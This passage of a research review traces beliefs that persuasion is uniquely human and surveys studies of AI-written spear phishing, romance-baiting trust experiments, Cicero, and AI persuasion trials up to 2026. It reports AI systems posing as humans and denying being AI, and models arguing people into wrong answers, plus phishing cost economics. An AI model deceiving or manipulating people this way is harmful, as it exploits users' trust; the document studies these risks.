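
McKinsey moved its estimates for social and emotional abilities by seven to 17 years, a large revision but smaller than the "decades" people sometimes claim. Only its estimate for language understanding moved by as much as 30 years. McKinsey kept part of the old ranking, since it still expected social and emotional abilities to arrive several years after logical reasoning and creativity, which it dated to around 2023.

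These dates are a poor guide to when machines become dangerous. Users had already confided in ELIZA, which came nowhere near matching people's emotional responses. Someone who read in 2017 that machines would not match them until 2048 might have mistakenly decided that work on manipulation could wait.

Frey and Osborne revisited their 2013 forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They explained that they had considered jobs that need human-level social intelligence safe from automation because progress in "basic text communication" had been slow. They now thought AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely, including many social tasks. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. Driverless vehicles were still working mostly in structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, although several cities had robotaxi trials.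 Frey and Osborne had expected computers to master truck driving before persuasion, but by 2023 AI had advanced faster in conversation than in driving on open roads.

Frey and Osborne made an exception for long-standing relationships that benefit from meeting in person. They pointed out that language models have no bodies, and that if AI writes everyone's love letters, people will have to make a good impression on the first date. They also cited research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and thought that trust built through personal relationships probably helps. They doubted that companies would let a program that regularly invents facts look after their most valued customers. Amazon gave big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI to negotiate smaller contracts. Frey and Osborne concluded that, as a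 rule of thumb, the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate.

The point about meeting in person is stronger, because a program that writes better still can't meet anyone in person. The point about reliability depended on how good the models were in 2023. Frey and Osborne suspected language models might be close to their limits, but the models went on to improve a great deal. Their rule of thumb also fits business relationships better than private ones. A company risks its reputation when it hands an important client to a chatbot, but a lonely person who talks to one every night has no such reason to hold back. Beth Barnes's 2021 forecast of companion chatbots did not assume they would need bodies.

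Frey and Osborne came close to describing this risk. They imagined a lonely shopper in a virtual world, surrounded by computer-generated "friends" who subtly nudge him to buy things, and called this the most plausible business model for such a world. They also mentioned that Microsoft's chatbot had tried to persuade a *New York Times* reporter to end his marriage, which nobody seems to have intended it to do. But they used the first example to show that machines could replace human salespeople, and the second to show that chatbots were too unreliable for many companies to trust. They concluded that without major breakthroughs, the bottlenecks they had identified in 2013 would continue to limit automation.

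### Why the list of human traits keeps changing

People seem to revise their idea of what is special about humans as machines improve. *The AI Effect*, a 2023 paper by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, reported experiments on this. Compared with participants who read about something else, those who read about advances in AI rated the attributes that set people apart from machines as more essential to being human.

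One explanation is that people whose self-respect depends on being cleverer than machines may defend it by valuing warmth instead when they learn of a clever machine. Turing suspected something similar in 1950, when he wrote that people wanted to believe in human superiority. This might explain why advice about empathy and trust became no less confident as chatbots got better at conversation.

Another explanation involves no self-deception. When calculation becomes cheap, the skills that remain scarce become more valuable, as Autor and colleagues' model predicts. A headteacher who puts more emphasis on teamwork after seeing what ChatGPT can do may just be responding to the job market. Santoro and Monin's experiments can't show which explanation accounts for the advice, because they measured what people consider essential to being human, and someone can rate love as the most human trait while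 still expecting a machine to imitate it very well.

### Did job forecasts affect work on AI risk?

These forecasts could have delayed work on manipulation, emotional dependence or social engineering only if the people who set priorities relied on them. The most direct known contact between the forecasters and people working on the risks of advanced AI was in Oxford. Frey and Osborne thanked Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and Anders Sandberg, who all worked on those risks, for their suggestions. They also cited Sandberg and Bostrom's work on copying a human brain into a computer. They thought such copying might overcome the social bottleneck, but didn't expect it to happen within the next decade or two.

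The acknowledgement proves that the two groups talked, but not that the economists persuaded anyone to neglect manipulation. The attention Bostrom gave to social manipulation in his book a year later is evidence against such influence. He and the economists both expected strong social abilities to come late, but they could have reached that view independently, because anyone who tried a chatbot in 2013 would have found it unimpressive.

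The case would be stronger with evidence such as a funder's memo or a laboratory's research plan that cited the economists as a reason to put off studying persuasion. None of the forecasts discussed here, or the advice that followed them, provides such evidence. The White House report comes closest, because a government that also made AI policy repeated the belief in its own name, but the report was about jobs and wages.

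An indirect influence is more plausible. Much of the public discussion of AI during the 2010s was about employment, and jobs that required social skills were seen as safe ones for workers to move into. Officials and executives who heard this repeatedly may have been slower to imagine a machine that uses social skills against people. This is an inference from what was widely said at the time, and nobody has measured the effect. Although the forecasts are good evidence that educated people held the belief, they are weak evidence that it changed what anyone did about risk.

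## 2016 to 2026: Automated social engineering, forecast and measured

Economists asked whether a computer could replace someone who persuades people for a living, and security researchers asked what would happen if it replaced a fraudster. Fraudsters have long either sent one message to a million strangers, expecting nearly all of them to ignore it, or researched one person and written something that person was likely to believe. The second method, called spear phishing, works better, but somebody has to do the research and writing for each target.

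### What a tailored message costs

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves preparing tailored emails by hand for four people. It took about 34 minutes per person. An AI system did the same job for about 4 cents. To estimate what a fraudster might earn, they assumed that 2.35% of clicks on a link lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136. If 54% of recipients click, as in their trial, each email brings in:

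0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73

Thirty-four minutes of work costs about $3.10 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and nearly $20 at the average American wage of $34.55. The fraudster therefore loses money on every email he writes by hand and makes about $1.69 on every automated one, before paying for the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that the system costs about $16,000 to build, which someone working for Russian wages would recover after targeting roughly 10,000 people.

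The 2.35% rate is the least reliable number here because it comes from legitimate online marketing; nobody had a credible figure for fraud. At 7.9%, the highest rate considered, an email earns about $5.80, and writing by hand is profitable in Russia but still not in the United States. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. But even at 2.35%, automated emails would be profitable if they fooled only a quarter as many people, since each would bring in about 43 cents and cost 4 cents.

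### The Twitter demonstration of 2016

In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully demonstrated a program that wrote Twitter posts tailored to individual users, each with a harmless link standing in for a malicious one. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) reports a test of 90 posts in which people clicked between 30% and 66% of the links within two days. The range is wide because automated programs also visit links, and the researchers could not always tell those visits from human clicks. Earlier large-scale phishing campaigns had click rates of 5% to 14%.

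Seymour and Tully also ran a two-hour race between their program and a person. The program reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and got at most 49. They wrote that the program outperformed humans, which is true of the totals. Its success rate was slightly lower, at 34% against 38%, so its advantage came from speed. They tested only one person, who used messages prepared in advance.

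Twitter was also an easy place to succeed, since its users expected short, casual posts and forgave broken English. An earlier program that emailed scammers had received two replies to 41 messages.

Seymour and Tully expected criminals to have this ability "in the near future" and published their work to encourage countermeasures. They were not surprised that a machine could deceive people, and wrote that machines had been fooling humans since ELIZA in 1966. The response seems to have been mainly more research and warnings. *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter* (2018), for example, used a method based on their tool to study how vulnerable American voters were before that year's midterm elections.

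### The malicious-use report of 2018

One of those warnings came from 26 researchers in AI, security and policy, following a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Dario Amodei, one of the 26, had also co-written the 2016 safety agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave deliberate misuse a single line.

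Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness, so that criminals could send tailored messages to huge numbers of people, perhaps without speaking their language. They thought convincing chatbots might win people's trust through longer conversations and might eventually pose as someone else on a video call. They also suggested that people who used a machine to deceive others would feel less empathy for their victims, and so might be more willing to attack.

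These predictions contradict the claim about effect. They also do not require a superhuman machine, which many AI safety researchers had seen as the source of danger. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Miles Brundage warned about both superhuman persuasion and abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour".

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although they noted that investigators would struggle to distinguish one from an attack that used ordinary automation. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected AI attacks within a year. Their recommendations were mostly about research and publication, such as considering misuse when choosing what to work on and assessing the risks of some work before publishing it. They did not propose testing whether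 a chatbot could win a stranger's trust.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI tried something close to that publication policy a year later. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and said the company would withhold the full version. OpenAI feared that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake content, or automate spam and phishing. Brundage, Amodei and Jack Clark worked on both the 2018 report and this announcement, so the report's warnings probably influenced the decision.

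OpenAI released four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. It used the nine months to look for misuse and to let outside researchers study the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how people respond to machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied extremist propaganda, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's text. None of these studies focused on personal fraud, although phishing and impersonation had been on OpenAI's original list.

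OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model. Its staff had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so. Solaiman and colleagues added that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from the model without substantial human oversight, and that the threat from less skilled criminals was less immediate than they had thought. They acknowledged that sophisticated groups might be operating undetected.

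Delaying a product is a sacrifice, so the staged release counts as action in a way that a list of dangers does not. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that it sparked debate, though some researchers still recommended the approach. The evidence from those nine months supports OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-2 was a poor tool for fraud. It has little bearing on later models, and OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable.

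### Trials of AI-written phishing

Researchers then began to compare phishing emails written by AI with those written by people, and people did better at first. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which emails written by humans deceived participants more often than emails from GPT-3. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails to 112 people recruited around a university. GPT-4 did better than generic phishing but much worse than people who followed an expert set of rules. A year later, Heiding and other colleagues ran a similar trial in which newer models did as well as people.

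| Share of recipients who clicked | 2023 trial (112 people) | 2024 trial (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The table makes progress look simpler than it was. In 2023 everyone in the AI group got the same email, whereas in 2024 the system wrote a different one for each person, so some of the gain may have come from tailoring rather than a better model. The human experts in 2024 wrote a single email for their whole group, and might have done better if they had spent half an hour on each recipient. With about 25 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Participants in both years had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click.

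Bethany and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing the staff of a large university, about 9,000 people, with emails that imitated internal messages. Overall, the AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals. They did about equally well when the message seemed to come from a supervisor, and significantly better when it referred to current events at the university. This is stronger evidence that machines had caught up with competent human writers by early 2024 than either of the smaller trials provides.

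Click rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the story a message tells, which can matter more than the writer's skill. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an experiment with 7,225 students in which 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% clicked on a message that threatened their course registration.

A later study, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), described earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI phishing as mixed. Instead of measuring clicks, it asked people what they would do with messages containing different amounts of detail about their workplace. People who know they are in a survey may judge an email quite differently from people going through their own inbox.

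### Trust built over a week

A scam email needs the victim's trust only for a moment, whereas romance-baiting scams build it over weeks. Criminals befriend or court someone by text, then steer them towards a fake investment. Brundage and colleagues had something close to this in mind when they wrote about chatbots and longer conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first controlled study of such a relationship with an undisclosed AI.

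The researchers told participants that they would get to know two people by text over seven days, but one was an AI system posing as a person. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and on the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% (about ten) installed it for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. Participants also reported significantly more emotional trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

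One participant said the AI "made me feel heard and understood", almost the same words Weizenbaum used in 1966 to explain the appeal of ELIZA's therapist persona. Another participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". Both remarks and the difference in trust count against the claim about effect.

The comparison with human fraudsters is less reliable. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part during their normal working hours. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and are often desperate because they are forced to do the work. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have wanted one more than the other. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped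 out.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level workers and many of them trafficked. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff spent their time finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported AI running the whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was cost. Automation is cheaper than labour at ordinary wages, but trafficked workers were paid so little that they still cost less than the models.

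### What the fraud statistics count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, the center received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams accounted for most of the AI-related losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts confirmed AI-assisted losses from these scams at $632 million, out of $8.6 billion in total investment scam losses.

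The FBI said the true figures could be higher, since a victim who never suspected AI has no reason to mention it. Other victims may blame AI wrongly. The category is also broad. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos, so the total does not measure how well machines persuade people in conversation.

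The figures also cannot show that AI caused the losses. The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This might be because AI makes fraud more lucrative, or because victims notice AI mainly in investment scams, which are expensive anyway. There are no earlier figures for comparison, since 2025 is the first year with a separate count. Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded from worldwide evidence that AI-assisted scams are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and harmful they are remain limited.

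### Did security researchers think deception needed a human?

The security researchers who wrote about AI did not believe the claim about effect. They believed, correctly, that tailored deception took a lot of human labour, and they expected machines to take over that labour. Seymour and Tully showed this happening in 2016, and Brundage and colleagues described most of the later threat in 2018. OpenAI was more relaxed about GPT-2 in 2019 because it had watched what people did with the model, but it expected better models to be more dangerous.

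Defences still lagged, mainly because simple fraud already worked and security skills were scarce. Beliefs about human uniqueness had little to do with it. Brundage and colleagues noted that most computer users remained vulnerable to basic attacks, and that 82% of the decision-makers in one survey reported a shortage of security skills. Bethany and colleagues cite an analysis of 113 million emails in which most attackers who had taken over an employee's account sent generic messages, and many still succeeded. An understaffed security team had good reason to deal with those attacks before preparing for ones nobody had documented.

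AI-written deception is also hard to filter. Heiding and colleagues observed in 2024 that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. The safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, which looked like friendly chat. The AI models in their study denied being AI, which is a problem for laws that require bots to identify themselves.

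AI can help defenders too. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 10% would fit that result. The university that Bethany and colleagues studied delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, so wrongly blocking 1% of them would lose 300,000 messages.

It is harder to explain why no one tested trust in extended conversations for so long. Brundage and colleagues raised the possibility in 2018, but Gressel and colleagues did not publish their trial until 2025. For much of that time, the models were too weak to keep up a false identity for a week, and OpenAI's partners had chosen to study propaganda and detection instead. Neither reason involves a belief that only people can deceive.

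The criminals came closer to that belief. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that scam bosses left the final stage, in which victims hand over their money, to their most skilled human staff. The bosses thought this stage required too much improvisation and too close a reading of the victim's emotions to trust to a machine.

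## 2019 to 2026: Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders

Since 2019, researchers have tested the scam bosses' assumption that skilled people are more persuasive than machines. Most of the tests have been about politics, factual beliefs and charitable giving, and in the early ones the machines were less persuasive.

### Project Debater

On 11 February 2019, an IBM program called Project Debater argued in San Francisco that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent, Harish Natarajan, held the record for the most wins in debating competitions. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. According to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), Natarajan won because the audience's support for subsidies fell from 79% before the debate to 62% after it, and opposition rose from 13%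 to 30%.

In the Los Angeles Times' *IBM artificial intelligence system debates a human and loses* (2019), Noam Slonim, the IBM researcher who had proposed the debating program, called connecting with people and convincing them "human territory". Chris Reed, a computer scientist who was in the audience, said in Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* that the program's missteps showed how "definingly human" debate is. Both remarks resemble the claim about effect, but the program did persuade some people, though less well than a champion debater. The belief also did not stop IBM from working on debate. IBM took it up after its machines had won at chess and a television quiz, so engineers may be drawn to a task because people think machines are bad at it. However, IBM was trying to build a good debater rather than study the harm one could do.

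The vote was weak evidence because 79% of the audience already agreed with the program, so it could win over at most 21%, whereas Natarajan could win over as much as 87%. VentureBeat (2019) reported that in another poll after the debate, more than half the audience said the program had enriched their knowledge, and about 20% said the same of Natarajan.

Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) reported a better test in *An autonomous debating system*. People read opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing who or what had written them. They rated Project Debater's speeches above those of every other fully automatic system tested, including one based on GPT-2, but significantly below those of expert debaters.

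Project Debater searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported or opposed a motion. It added arguments that people had written in advance for common types of debate, and arranged everything with templates. Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single model could do all this. They also explained that debating is harder for a machine than chess because a debate often has no clear winner for a program to learn from, and nobody had a large enough collection of debates to train on. Both obstacles turned out to be avoidable, because language models learned to argue from ordinary writing and researchers can score persuasion by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2021 that such scoring would be cheap.

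### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises they don't have to keep, and then all move at once. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling the other players it was an AI. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. They described the ability to persuade and build relationships as a powerful skill in Diplomacy. One newspaper called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery".

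Cicero used a planning program to predict what the other players would do and choose moves, and a language model to turn those plans into messages. A good score could therefore come from good planning alone.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured Cicero's persuasiveness separately from its success at winning Diplomacy. In 24 new games with 69 human participants, they asked players to enter their intended moves before negotiating. They counted a player as persuaded if the player then made a move that someone else had suggested and that was not in the original plan. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade humans succeeded, compared with 21.1% of humans' attempts to persuade each other.

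When versions of Cicero played each other, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The most useful form of communication added 0.2, and the true effect could be zero. Cicero seems to have won by planning well. The comparison with human persuaders is less certain, because players in the new games knew that some opponents were programs and may have discounted those opponents' suggestions.

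### GPT-4 and firmly held beliefs

By 2023 the evidence was less one-sided. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which people rated vaccine messages by GPT-3 as more effective than those of a public health authority. A review of many experiments by Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang, also from 2023, found AI about as persuasive as people on average.

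Francesco Salvi and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a much more capable model, in live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received demographic details about the participant. GPT-4 with those details had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent did. In other words, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

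Many people took this as evidence that personal data makes AI persuasive. The first version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), found no significant advantage over humans for GPT-4 without personal data, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) inferred that personalisation was "crucial". That inference requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data. The published article reported a significant difference between the two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced it to a calculation error. The corrected result (P = 0.07) falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so the experiment leaves the value of personal data uncertain.

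In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment on much more firmly held beliefs, in which 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with GPT-4. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) summarises the result as a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. With an average response, a person who had been 80% sure that the moon landings were faked would end up about 64% sure.

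Later experiments count against the explanation that believers listened because they saw a machine as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people perceived the AI as human. For conspiracy theories about health, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeeded despite being perceived as AI. Costello and others have since shown that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

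### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated what caused these effects. Several of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with 19 language models, and varied the models' size, training and instructions. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

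| Change to the AI system | Extra persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

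Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's beliefs, rather than how raters would judge it. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one with the highest predicted effect. With this help, a language model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people at least as well as the older version of GPT-4o. Controlling access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people from building persuasive ones.

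The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judgement and draws out personal experience, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, also did worse. Either the models were bad at these techniques or the techniques work less well in a text chat with a stranger. Either way, the models changed minds without relying on the sympathetic listening that people often consider essential to persuasion.

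Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true. Under other instructions, 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but only 62% were when it was told to use information. Falsehood did not seem to help in itself, though. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model trying to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

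### Persuaders with money at stake

Human persuaders in a study may do badly because they have no reason to try. Liu and colleagues (often cited under Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author) paid theirs for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

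Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, where Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. People working alone got 70.2% of questions right, compared with 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, though it was better at promoting wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the humans had taken part in the earlier experiment.

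Both models also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about one point with each question, while the humans stayed level. Quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later suggestions less often (60.5%, down from 72.6%). This did not happen with human persuaders. Catching a machine in a falsehood therefore seems to protect people somewhat, at least where they can recognise one, but most victims of fraud don't get to practise on ten questions first.

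### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three were about British policy issues.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
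|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
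| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best persuaders in every group except the first could win up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, nobody beat the AI average. The AI's lead also held on all ten issues.

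The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their average persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more of their £1 bonus on average.

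Caffier and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when people only read short appeals. AI-written posts raised significantly more money than posts by researchers trained in behavioural science or by paid members of the public, but participants could give away only 10 cents and the differences were small. They also wrote that persuasion had "long been considered a uniquely human capacity", so researchers on the subject see this belief as part of its history.

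### Speed, length and the number of claims

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and write about as much as a debater. The AI's estimated lead over coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants stayed for just as many turns with the slower AI as with the faster one, so the loss did not come from bored participants leaving early.

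Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation. The limits cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, AI had no significant advantage over humans.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not complete. The experiment changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims. The reported increase after coaching also implies that debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Each of their claims was apparently more persuasive, or they did something else well. Nobody knows why claims help. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely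 to include the one argument that persuades a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Later experiments did not support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that confident words such as "completely" and "totally" helped Claude persuade people. In those experiments, AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Quiz takers could sometimes catch Claude because they knew the answer, but few people know enough about ten areas of public policy to check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

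Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers without knowing which of the two they were talking to. They also rated it higher for enjoyment, strength of argument and all 14 questions about why they might have donated. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that high ratings on every measure may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. In the policy experiments, slowing and shortening the AI's messages lowered people's sense of being understood by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, and lowered ratings for learning and strength of argument by about 11.8 points each. People apparently feel better understood when they get long, prompt answers, which an AI can give to many people at once.

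### Signing a petition

Stating an opinion in a survey takes no effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

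If changing opinions and getting signatures worked in the same way, the researchers expected the tactics that changed opinions most to produce the most signatures, but they found no such pattern. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signatures most, by 23.7 points. The experiments, with only 15 conditions in one and eight in the other, could have missed a moderate relationship, but the reversal for information is harder to dismiss.

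Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support a petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign might therefore use one approach to win over opponents and another to get its supporters to act. The number of claims AI makes may explain why it beats human debaters at changing minds, but it does not explain well how AI gets people to act. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they show that AI can get people to act but not that it does so better than a human canvasser.

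### From a paid survey to a campaign

Nearly all these experiments paid people to take part, but a campaign has to attract its own audience. Suppose a campaign messages a million voters and 1% of them stay for a full conversation. If those 10,000 people move by 13 points on average, the average for the whole million moves by 0.13 points. A leaflet that moved all million voters by 0.2 points would have a larger effect overall.

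The 1% is invented, and the experiments give little idea of the real figure. Some evidence suggests that people do not mind such conversations. Participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, and the researchers knew of no competing demands on that time, such as children or television.

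The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, little of AI's effect was left after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The lasting effects suggest that participants weren't only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But when participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A campaign would have to hold its conversations close to the vote or repeat them. Repetition might build up the effect, or the effect might wear off, as it did in the quiz.

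*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's ability to correct people's misconceptions about economics in conversation, and found that it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that merely labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

Elections may still be vulnerable to AI persuasion. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes experiments in which talking to an AI advocate shifted people's candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. None of the experiments described here measured how people actually voted.

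### Which version of the claim about effect is false

The conspiracy experiment was enough to refute the claim that machines cannot change people's minds in 2024, since it changed beliefs that people cared about and the change lasted for months. The petition and donation results show that machines can also change what people do.

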